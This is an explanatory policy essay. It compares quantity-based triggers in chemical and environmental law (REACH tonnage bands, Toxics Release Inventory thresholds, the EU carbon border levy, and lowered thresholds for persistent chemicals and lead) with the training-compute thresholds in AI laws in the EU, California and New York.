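# Quantity thresholds in chemical and environmental regulation as precedents for AI compute triggers

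## What quantity triggers are, in chemical law and in AI law

A quantity trigger is a legal rule that imposes duties once a measured amount passes a stated number. Chemical and environmental laws have used such rules for about half a century. A company that makes a tonne of a substance a year in the European Union has to register it, an American factory that handles enough of a listed toxic chemical has to report what it releases, and a large enough boiler needs a permit for its carbon dioxide emissions. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the EU have written the same kind of rule for artificial intelligence, where the measured amount is the computation a developer uses to train a model.

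Quantity triggers are attractive because nobody can test every chemical or every model in depth, and an amount is much easier to establish than a harm.

### The parts of a trigger

REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, has all the usual parts of a quantity trigger. The unit is the tonne of a single substance, the number is one, and the time window is a year. Each manufacturer or importer is counted separately, so ten firms that each make 900 kilograms of the same substance don't have to register it, though together they make nine tonnes. *Registration*, a guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, lists the exemptions, which include medicines, food, polymers and (after a notification) substances for process research. Under the motto "No Data No Market", a firm that reaches the threshold must register the substance before selling it.

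The last part of a quantity trigger is the power to amend it. REACH's one-tonne threshold is in the body of the regulation, so changing it takes a new act of the European Parliament and the Council. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives that power to the European Commission. Under paragraph 3 of *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the Commission is to change the computation threshold by delegated act (a rule it adopts itself, subject to objection by Parliament or Council) when the state of the art calls for it.

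### Hazard, exposure and risk

Hazard is the harm a thing can do, exposure is how much of it reaches people or nature, and risk depends on both. Chlorine, which waterworks buy by the tonne to disinfect drinking water, is hazardous because it burns the lungs. A sealed one-tonne container exposes nobody. If one kilogram escapes into a closed room of 100 cubic metres, the air holds roughly 3,400 parts per million of chlorine, more than 300 times the 10 parts per million that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health treats as immediately dangerous to life or health. The escaped kilogram therefore carries a greater risk than the sealed tonne. The safety assessment under REACH follows the same logic, in three steps that the Health and Safety Authority lists as hazard assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterisation.

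Regulators count tonnes because tonnage is a rough guide to exposure. The hazard per kilogram of a given substance stays the same from year to year, and more kilograms in trade generally mean more people handling it and more chances of a leak. Tonnage doesn't show how hazardous one substance is compared with another, which is why REACH also requires test data. The method depends on a stable hazard per unit, and the main doubt about applying it to AI is whether a unit of computation has one.

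### Five laws that count quantities

REACH requires firms to supply more data on a substance as their volume of it grows. The list of required tests gets longer at each tonnage band (1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 tonnes or more a year). From 10 tonnes, the registrant must also write a chemical safety report, which sets out the conditions for using the substance safely. A firm whose output rises into a higher band has to update its file. Before assigning a registration number, the European Chemicals Agency checks that the file is complete, not that the substance is safe.

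The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which the US Congress created in 1986, requires public reports from facilities that handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. A facility in a covered industry with the equivalent of ten or more full-time employees must report if, in a calendar year, it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. Some persistent chemicals have much lower thresholds. The thresholds apply to the amount a facility handles, but the report covers what it releases or sends away as waste, so a facility can be required to report on a chemical even if it released almost none of it.

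Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a US law of 1976, anyone who wants to make or import a chemical that is new to the US market must by default notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days ahead, whatever the amount. Since amendments in 2016, the agency has had to reach a finding on the chemical's risk before production can start. Chemicals made in low volumes can be exempted through a shorter review.

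Clean Air Act permits are the strictest of the American examples. A plant counts as a major source, and needs an operating permit, if it could emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, even if it actually emits less. The thresholds are lower for hazardous pollutants and for regions with bad air. New major plants also need a preconstruction permit, which requires them to install pollution controls.

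The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) has covered large emitters of greenhouse gases since 2005. A combustion plant is covered if its capacity, measured as the heat its burners could release at full load (rated thermal input), is above 20 megawatts. Its operator needs a permit, must monitor emissions, and must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent that the plant actually emits.

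### FLOP and training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 processor, which at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such processors a week, or 5,300 of them ten weeks, though real clusters run slower than their rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, at 2024 prices and under rather optimistic assumptions.

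A chemical maker's tonnage count resets to zero each January, whereas a model's training compute total never resets.

Deciding which computation to count is harder. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of data, then improve it by fine-tuning on smaller sets or by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own outputs. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known regularities between compute and performance describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, with 14% the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to measure again after every fine-tuning. The argument about fine-tuning's small share is weaker now because developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count some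 computation beyond pre-training. A recital of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and both American state laws in the table below include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### The compute triggers at December 2026

| Trigger | The line | What crossing it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Presumption of systemic risk; notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
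| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security of the model and test results | Signed October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Published safety disclosures, with more owed by developers above $500 million in revenue | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
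| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Published transparency report; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours; more owed by developers above $500 million in revenue | Enacted 2025, rewritten 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The European number creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's July 2025 guidelines confirm that the developer can then argue, from the model's actual capabilities, that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service has kept up to date through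 2026, gives the two dates in the table. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the enforcement powers include evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The American executive order had little time to take effect before it was revoked in January 2025. Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, though outside researchers estimated that one model had passed the lower threshold for biological models.

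SB 53 adopted the order's threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the definitions as "to be updated annually", but the law only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first recommendations as due to the Legislature by 1 January 2027.

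New York's duties can start before the compute count reaches 10^26, although the wording "trained using" suggests otherwise. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much computing power. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

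Illinois has SB 315, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had already listed the state in June 2025 among those considering safety-transparency bills for frontier developers. A proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 FLOP was under discussion in late 2026 but had no legal force. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

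### Opening scrutiny or deciding what is acceptable

Regulators can use a threshold to decide which activities to examine or whether an activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is fit only for the first use, as an "initial filter". More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error on the training task), lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Because each link is imperfect, compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They conclude that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. A compute threshold should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. If the tests show that an early precaution was unnecessary, the developer should be free to drop it.

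Compute works well as the filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Cutting compute to avoid the rule also generally makes the model worse. California's statutory criteria for revising its definitions similarly favour early and simple determinations that outsiders can verify, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

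Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use the term "risk acceptance criteria" for the conditions under which an organisation accepts a risk, and give examples from older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. These limits are set by the likelihood of harm, unlike a trigger based on a count of FLOP. For AI, Koessler and colleagues would rely for now mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. They regard risk thresholds as better in principle, but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base the decision on.

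Most chemical triggers are filters on this account. Crossing a TRI threshold requires a facility to file a report but doesn't restrict what it does. Under REACH, a company that makes or imports a tonne of a substance a year must register it. The Clean Air Act's threshold has a stronger effect, because a new major plant may not be built without a permit, but crossing the threshold only starts the review, and the permit's conditions depend on what control equipment can achieve. The AI Act is harder to place, because its duty to mitigate systemic risks applies as soon as a model is classified as having them. Heim and Koessler see no conflict with using compute as a filter, so long as the codes of practice under the act vary the measures with the results of testing.

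Heim and Koessler's defence of the compute threshold as only a filter works better for harmless models above the line than for dangerous models below it. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some reporting and testing, and in the EU can contest the classification. A dangerous model below the line may get no further scrutiny. Sara Hooker, whose criticism Heim and Koessler answer, had warned that compute thresholds could soon be obsolete. Calling the threshold a filter does not address that concern, because the filter still determines which models the regulator examines. In the EU, the Commission can also designate models that fall below the threshold. New York's definition of a frontier model has no such backstop, so it excludes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, whatever that model can do.

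## How the threshold numbers were chosen

No experiment has shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations or that a chemical becomes dangerous at one tonne a year, so lawmakers have to choose the numbers on other grounds. REACH grades its duties by volume, and Congress wrote round figures into the statute for the Toxics Release Inventory. The EU calculated the threshold for its carbon border levy from a coverage target. The compute thresholds are best understood by comparison with the largest models of 2023.

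### Volume bands in REACH

Before REACH, EU law required the maker of any substance that reached the market after September 1981 to notify the authorities and supply test results once the quantity reached 10 kilograms a year. The roughly 100,000 substances already on sale were exempt. National authorities had to examine these one at a time, and by 2001 they had picked out only about 140 for assessment. In a white paper that year, the European Commission estimated that the older substances made up more than 99% of the tonnage on the market. It also argued that testing from 10 kilograms discouraged firms from developing new chemicals, since they could keep selling old ones without testing them.

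REACH set a single registration threshold of one tonne a year for old and new substances. This was a hundred times the previous threshold for new substances, so a firm that makes 500 kilograms a year of one no longer has to register it. For old substances it was the first general threshold, and it limited registration to those sold in larger amounts, which by the white paper's estimate were about 30,000 of roughly 100,000. In effect, the EU gave up data on small amounts of new chemicals to get data on large amounts of old ones.

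The duties increase in steps above one tonne. Article 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), REACH's legal text, ties each step to an annex that lists the data a firm must submit.

| Tonnes a year, per firm | What the firm owes | Examples | General deadline for existing substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Annex VII data | Flammability, solubility, a mutation test in bacteria, toxicity to water fleas | 31 May 2018 |
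| 10 to 100 | Annex VIII data as well, and a chemical safety report | A 28-day toxicity study, toxicity to fish | 31 May 2018 |
| 100 to 1,000 | Proposals for Annex IX tests as well | A 90-day toxicity study, a study of harm to unborn animals | 31 May 2013 |
| 1,000 or more | Proposals for Annex X tests as well | The unborn-animal study in a second species, sometimes a cancer study | 30 November 2010 |

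From 100 tonnes, the firm sends proposals for the costlier tests, and the European Chemicals Agency examines them before any animal testing begins. Firms that register the same substance have to share their data, and the Health and Safety Authority says new studies should be done "only as a last resort". A firm need not write the safety report for an intermediate (a substance made only to be turned into another) if it keeps the substance under strictly controlled conditions.

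The preamble gives the reasons for these choices. The regulation ties data requirements to volume because volume gives an indication of exposure. To keep costs down for small producers, it limits new toxicity tests in the lowest band to priority substances. For an existing substance between 1 and 10 tonnes, a firm must submit only the physical and chemical data unless the substance is likely to be especially harmful, for instance by causing cancer, or is likely to be hazardous and has uses that spread it widely. The regulation staggers the deadlines so that authorities and companies do not have to deal with every existing substance at once.

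Hazard also affected the deadlines. According to *Registration of Chemicals*, a page by Cyprus's Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance, the 2010 deadline applied to substances in the top categories for causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm at one tonne or more, and to substances very toxic to aquatic life, with lasting effects, at 100 tonnes or more. So a firm with five tonnes of a known carcinogen had to register by 2010, while one with five tonnes of a substance outside those classes had until 2018.

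The exposure argument supports stricter requirements for a 1,000-tonne chemical than for a 10-tonne one, but it doesn't explain why the step comes at 10 tonnes rather than 8 or 20. The bands are powers of ten, and the old notification law already called for more tests at 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Much of the choice seems to come from convenience and habit, and the hazard exceptions correct for this where volume would be most misleading.

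### Round figures in the Toxics Release Inventory

The US Congress set the default reporting thresholds for the Toxics Release Inventory in section 313 of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, according to the EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006). The thresholds are 25,000 pounds for making or processing a chemical and 10,000 pounds for using it in other ways. The statute contains no formula that produces these numbers.

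Congress did phase in the two higher thresholds. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018), in *Toxic Assets*, a study of how house prices respond to the register, give a threshold of 75,000 pounds in the first reporting year, 50,000 in the second and 25,000 in the third. The first reporting year was 1987, so a factory that processed 60,000 pounds of a listed chemical every year first had to report for 1988, and one that processed 30,000 pounds first had to report for 1989. As with REACH's deadlines, the largest handlers went first and the smaller ones had time to set up their records.

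The threshold for "otherwise use" was 10,000 pounds from the start. It applies to chemicals that help with the work but don't end up in the product, such as a solvent for cleaning metal parts. A larger share of such a chemical is likely to evaporate or leave as waste, which would be a sensible reason for a lower threshold, though the statute doesn't state one.

Congress was more explicit about later changes. If the EPA revises a threshold, the new threshold must still result in reporting on a "substantial majority" of total releases of the chemical at the facilities the section covers. Congress did not specify a percentage. The limit to covered facilities matters because a factory in an unlisted industry had no duty to report at any quantity. In reporting year 1998 the EPA added seven industries, including coal and oil power plants and metal mining. Moulton and colleagues quote the agency's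 head, Carol Browner, announcing that the national total had nearly tripled, to 7.3 billion pounds. The default thresholds had not changed, and the limited list of industries had excluded more releases than the 25,000-pound threshold had.

### Working back from a coverage target

The EU's carbon border levy (the carbon border adjustment mechanism) charges importers for the greenhouse gases emitted abroad in making goods such as steel and cement. At first, only consignments worth up to €150 were exempt, which excluded few importers. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the Commission's 2021 forecast was about 20,000 importers a year, but customs data for October 2023 to September 2024 pointed to about 200,000. Many of them imported very little. Among those importing less than 50 tonnes, the median value of a year's goods was about €1,600, while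 complying would cost an estimated €5,440 to €6,900 a year.

Commission staff based the threshold on weight instead of value because weight tracks emissions better. They also applied it to each importer's total for the year instead of to single consignments, so that importers could not stay under it by splitting shipments. In the proposal text reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission argued that a weight threshold would require no additional data from importers, since they already declare the weight of their goods to customs.

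Staff first calculated each importer's emissions by multiplying the tonnes of each product by a default figure for emissions per tonne and adding up the results. Then they worked out what share of all emissions came from importers above each of several possible thresholds.

| Threshold, tonnes a year | Importers released | Importers left (estimate) | Emissions still covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 34,000 | 99.81% |
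| 30 | 89% | 22,000 | 99.51% |
| 50 | 91% | 18,000 | 99.27% |
| 70 | 92% | 16,000 | 99.06% |
| 150 | 94.5% | 11,000 | 98.38% |
| 500 | 97% | 6,000 | 96.43% |

A 50-tonne threshold exempts about 182,000 of the 200,000 importers from the levy and leaves out 0.73% of the emissions. The goods average 1.55 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of weight, so an importer exactly at the threshold accounts for about 78 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The table also shows that raising the threshold above 50 tonnes loses much more coverage for each importer exempted. Going from 10 to 50 tonnes exempts 16,000 more importers and reduces coverage by 0.54 percentage points, while going from 50 to 500 exempts only 12,000 more and reduces it by 2.84 points.

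The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025) turned this into a rule. The threshold must keep 99% of emissions in scope, plus a margin of 0.25 percentage points in case trade patterns shift, and the Commission rounds the result to the nearest ten tonnes. Linear interpolation between the table's rows gives 99.25% coverage at about 52 tonnes, which rounds to 50. Without the margin, the result would be about 77 tonnes, which rounds to 80. The Commission repeats the calculation every year and amends the threshold if the new result differs from it by more than 15 tonnes.

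The threshold does not apply to electricity or hydrogen, partly because those sectors don't have many small importers (64 firms account for 92% of the hydrogen emissions). An importer who goes over 50 tonnes owes the levy on the whole year's goods, including the first 50 tonnes. That gives a firm at 49 tonnes a strong reason to stop there or split its business. National authorities must disregard arrangements that have no valid commercial reason and mainly serve to stay below the threshold, and the Commission sends them a list of importers that pass 90% of it.

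The percentages are less exact than they look. Staff analysed 175,000 importers, who accounted for 89% of the emissions, and extrapolated the rest. They used default emission figures, and coverage at the 50-tonne threshold exceeds the 99.25% target by only 0.02 percentage points. Even so, anyone with the customs data can check the threshold or argue for a different target, which is not possible with the TRI's 25,000 pounds.

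The method worked because the Commission could calculate total emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever importer's goods it came from, so 0.73% of the emissions is also 0.73% of the harm. Nobody can calculate what share of the risk from AI comes from models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### The largest models of 2023

When the US and EU set their compute thresholds, they had only a handful of very large models for reference. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. On that estimate, GPT-4 was the largest known model when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and the order's threshold of 10^26 was nearly five times higher. That December, the EU's negotiators settled on 10^25, about half of GPT-4's total and a fifth of the 5 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates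 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced the same month and released in February 2024.

Neither the executive order nor the AI Act includes a calculation to justify its compute threshold. The order set 10^26 operations as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. The AI Act ties its threshold to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

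Heim and Koessler compare three possible thresholds as of mid-2024. A threshold of 10^26 covered only models trained with more compute than any then known. Such models are the hardest to predict, so they are the most important to include, but a regulator who uses this threshold may miss dangerous models below it. A threshold of 10^25 covered the leading models of the day, some of which already showed warning signs of dangerous capabilities. A threshold of 10^24 would have been very cautious and would have burdened many developers of harmless models.

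They also point out that a model can improve after its main training run. Fine-tuning and similar enhancements can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. A regulator who picks 10^26 should therefore believe that no existing model is worrying, even with those enhancements. To allow for better enhancements in future, the regulator could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety buffer, so someone worried about what a 10^26 model can do today would set it at 10^25.

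The American threshold of 10^26 started out above every known model, but models soon passed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes in its median scenario that the compute of the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. At that rate, the largest model reaches a threshold five times higher in about a year. The first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, 16 months after the order. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, so its general threshold never covered a released model in that data, though a developer with such a run under way would have had to report it. California and New York then adopted the same threshold. If David Sacks was right in late 2026 that 10^25 is about 100 times below the leading models, the largest training runs are now near 10^27, about ten times the American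 threshold.

The compute thresholds also separate developers by budget. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that reaching 10^25 costs about $10.4 million and reaching 10^26 about $104 million, including an extra 50% for failed runs and bugs. He thought very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected when drafting the law. Anthropic is one of the regulated companies, but the Commission's tenfold error over its carbon importers shows how easily a regulator can make such an underestimate.

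### How many models are above the lines

In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had reported crossing 10^25, and a few others that outsiders had estimated to be above it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above the threshold and could not rule out another 22. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It estimated many of the others from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute. It puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25, and if that is too high by a factor of 2.2, the model is below the threshold. Developers know their own totals, so the uncertainty is mainly a problem for outsiders who want to check whether everyone has notified.

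Two forecasts from 2025 show a steep rise in the number of models above the compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. By the end of 2028, it projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment and on how many developers train near the frontier. Its median for 2030 is 235, with 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. These counts include only notable models that needed a new training run, so they leave out obscure models and later versions built on the same run. A law that counted every version separately would cover more models.

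A regulator's workload grows with these totals unless someone raises the threshold. Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date, and it caught a median of only 14 to 16 models a year. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act already points toward this approach, because the group of "the most advanced" models changes over time and the threshold used to identify them should change too. But a moving threshold stops covering some models that have not become any safer. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered when the largest run was 10^26 but not once the largest run reached 10^27, even though its capabilities were the same. Under REACH, by contrast, a firm's duties on a 10-tonne chemical don't lapse because another firm starts making 10,000 tonnes of a different one.

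## Lower reporting thresholds for persistent chemicals and lead

In its first thirteen reporting years, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) used the same default thresholds for every chemical. In 1999, a factory could process 20,000 pounds of mercury without having to report it, just as it could with methanol. The EPA lowered the thresholds for 18 chemicals and groups in October 1999 and for lead in January 2001, and Congress set a low threshold for another family of chemicals in 2019. By early 2024, the table of exceptions in the EPA's *Lower thresholds for chemicals of special concern* (2024) had 23 entries, with thresholds ranging from 0.1 grams to 100 pounds.

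### The substantial-majority test

Any reporting threshold that the EPA revises must still cover a substantial majority of a chemical's releases. When the agency proposed in January 1999 to lower thresholds for the first time, several commenters said it had no power to do so. A lower threshold always meets the requirement, because it covers every release that the old one covered. The commenters argued that Congress would not have written a requirement that lower thresholds could never fail, and so must have meant to allow only increases.

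The EPA answered these objections in its 1999 final rule, *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals*. The statute permits a "different" threshold, which can be lower or higher. Representative Edgar, one of the law's sponsors, had told the House that the test for changing a threshold mattered especially for increases. The agency also pointed to polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of long-lived industrial chemicals that Congress had put on the original list. The EPA had received six reports on PCBs under the default thresholds.

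The test's strictness depends on which releases the baseline includes. One commenter wanted reporting to cover two-thirds of the releases from all facilities in the covered industries, including those that handle too little to report. Suppose that the reporting facilities release 40 tons of a chemical a year and the smaller ones release 60. A lower threshold that raised the reported amount from 40 tons to 60 would then fail, and the existing threshold would stay in place even though it captures less. The EPA's baseline included only releases that were already reported, which are the 40 tons in this example, so any reduction in the threshold passes. This gives the more sensible result, but it means the test doesn't limit how low the threshold can go.

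Opponents of the later lead rule argued that if nothing in the statute stops the EPA from choosing a threshold of zero, Congress has unconstitutionally handed over its power to legislate. They relied on a 1999 appeals court decision against the agency's air quality standards. The EPA replied that it could only set a reporting threshold between zero and 25,000 pounds, and only for facilities of a certain size in listed industries. The Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's reasoning six weeks after the lead rule appeared.

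### Sorting chemicals by persistence and bioaccumulation

The 1999 rule lowered the thresholds for PBT chemicals, which are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic. The agency measures persistence by half-life, the time natural processes take to destroy half of a given amount. A chemical counts as persistent if its half-life is at least two months in water, soil or sediment, or at least two days in air. After a year, less than 2% of a release is left if the half-life is two months, and a quarter is left if it is six months.

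Bioaccumulation is the build-up of a chemical in living things. The usual measure is the chemical's concentration in an aquatic organism divided by its concentration in the surrounding water, and the EPA set the cutoff at 1,000. At that ratio, fish in water with one microgram of the chemical per litre would contain about one milligram per kilogram.

Several international agreements had used stricter cutoffs, a half-life of six months and a ratio of 5,000, to pick out chemicals for bans or severe restrictions. The EPA considered these cutoffs too strict for a programme that only collects and publishes information, but used them to define a second class of "highly" persistent and bioaccumulative chemicals with a lower reporting threshold.

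| Class | Half-life in water, soil or sediment | Concentration ratio | Yearly threshold | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBT | 2 months or more | 1,000 or more | 100 pounds | The pesticides aldrin and trifluralin |
| Highly persistent and bioaccumulative | 6 months or more | 5,000 or more | 10 pounds | Mercury, PCBs |
| Dioxins (a special case of the second class) | 6 months or more | 5,000 or more | 0.1 gram | 17 related compounds |

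These thresholds apply equally to making, processing and otherwise using a chemical. The old threshold for processors was 25,000 pounds, which is 250 and 2,500 times higher.

Both criteria concern exposure more than hazard. A pound of a chemical that lasts for years and concentrates in fish can reach far more people than a pound that breaks down within a week. Toxicity determines whether a chemical is listed, but not whether its threshold is 100 or 10 pounds. Because vanadium is toxic, the same rule extended its listing to every form of the metal except alloys, but kept the default thresholds.

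The EPA started from the view that persistence and bioaccumulation justify low thresholds, then considered the burden on industry and how the reports would be spread across facilities. The criteria alone don't determine the numbers 100 and 10, which are round like the ones Congress chose in 1986, but the difference between the two classes has a stated and measurable basis.

Dioxins needed a separate threshold because they arise in tiny amounts, mostly as by-products of combustion and chemical production. According to the EPA's *PBT Chemicals Actions*, their listing began with a 1996 petition from the group Communities for a Better Environment. Many commenters wanted a threshold of zero, but the EPA preferred 0.1 gram because facilities could then tell whether they had to report. The threshold applies to the combined weight of the 17 compounds, although they differ in potency. Toxic equivalents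 address this problem.

For PBT chemicals, the EPA also withdrew several exemptions that would have made the lower thresholds ineffective. The "de minimis" exemption had let facilities ignore small concentrations of a chemical in a mixture when adding up their totals. Facilities with little waste had been able to file a short form without release figures, and others could report a range instead of a number or round half a pound down to zero. The EPA let some facilities use the short form for PBT chemicals again for a few years from 2006. For dioxins, facilities have to report releases above 100 micrograms.

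### What the 1999 rule added to the register

The EPA expected the rule to bring in 19,990 more reports a year from 11,257 facilities, of which 3,114 had never reported to the TRI. It put the cost to industry at $145 million in the first year and $80 million a year after that, or about $4,000 per report. Small businesses made up 4,400 of the roughly 6,300 businesses affected. The agency estimated that 17 of them would spend 1% to 3% of their revenue on compliance in the first year, that five would do so in later years, and that none would spend more. The analysis covered only firms that would file at least one report, so it left out those that would have to check their quantities and would find they were below the threshold.

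Most of the new reports would come from trace contaminants. Eight pesticides accounted for only 264 expected reports, while mercury and polycyclic aromatic compounds (PACs), which occur in oil, tar and soot, accounted for 12,512. A power plant whose coal contains 0.1 parts per million of mercury reaches the new 10-pound threshold after burning 50,000 tons. To reach the old 10,000-pound threshold for use, it would have had to burn 50 million tons in a year, more than any plant does, so the mercury in coal went almost entirely unreported. The agency also expected 2,310 additional reports on PCBs, for which it had previously received six.

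A threshold for trace amounts depends heavily on good concentration data. Between the proposal and the final rule, the EPA raised the PAC threshold from 10 pounds to 100, yet its estimate of the number of PAC reports went up from 4,699 to 7,166. The increase came from new data on the PAC content of distillate fuel oil, which about 18,000 manufacturing facilities burned.

EPA did not forecast how many pounds of releases the reports would cover. It said that most of the data for a forecast would not exist until the rule took effect, and that studies done before the TRI had also poorly predicted what facilities later reported. It added that the value of the information does not grow in proportion to the pounds reported. In the lead rule, it compared the TRI to fuel economy stickers, which are not twice as useful on a car that gets 30 miles per gallon as on one that gets 15.

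The comparison is fair, but it doesn't let the EPA show that a 10-pound threshold is better than one of 5 or 50 pounds. Unlike the European Commission with its carbon levy, the EPA could only count reports and estimate their cost.

### Lead and the test for metals

In August 1999 the EPA proposed a threshold of 10 pounds for lead and its compounds. The final rule, the EPA's *Lead and Lead Compounds; Lowering of Reporting Thresholds* (2001), set it at 100 pounds. Lead easily met the criterion for high persistence, since no natural process destroys a metal. The agency had also provisionally found lead highly bioaccumulative, but after the comments it deferred that finding and classified lead only as "bioaccumulative", which put it in the 100-pound class. Lead in stainless steel, brass and bronze stayed at the old thresholds while the EPA studied alloys.

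Several commenters objected that the EPA had developed its criteria largely from data on organic (carbon-based) chemicals. Bacteria, sunlight or water can break these chemicals down into something harmless, so half-life distinguishes one from another. Metals are elements, which don't break down, so every metal passes the persistence test. One commenter pointed out that by the same reasoning every organic compound is persistent, because carbon is also an element.

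The EPA replied that a lead compound is toxic because of its lead, which remains whatever the compound turns into, while an organic compound is toxic because of its structure, which can be destroyed. This answers the comparison with carbon, but it also means that every metal meets the persistence criterion, so whether a metal qualifies for a lower threshold depends on bioaccumulation.

The EPA's review found that lead's bioaccumulation ratio varied widely between species. It was 42 and 45 in two species of freshwater fish, 499 to 1,700 in freshwater invertebrates, up to 4,985 in blue mussels and more than 10,000 in some algae. Lead would have failed the test based on those two fish, passed based on the mussels and qualified for the stricter class based on the algae. The EPA treated all aquatic organisms as equally relevant and accepted a valid value above 1,000 in any species as evidence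 of bioaccumulation. It also agreed that the ratio can change with the concentration in the water, so for a metal it depends partly on how the experiment was set up.

Other commenters wanted the agency to consider whether lead in the environment is in a form that organisms can absorb, arguing that lead in an insoluble mineral poses little danger. The EPA answered that one lead compound can turn into another, and that local conditions affect absorption so much that no single set of conditions could represent the whole country. For example, fish in slightly acidic water, at pH 6.0, take up three times as much lead as fish at pH 7.5.

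The evidence from people was stronger. Lead has a half-life of about 25 days in adult blood but more than 25 years in bone. Commenters attacked the aquatic studies but did not refute these findings. The EPA allowed a chemical to qualify as bioaccumulative on human evidence alone, so the 100-pound threshold has a sound basis even if the aquatic tests suit metals badly. The case for a 10-pound threshold relied much more on those tests.

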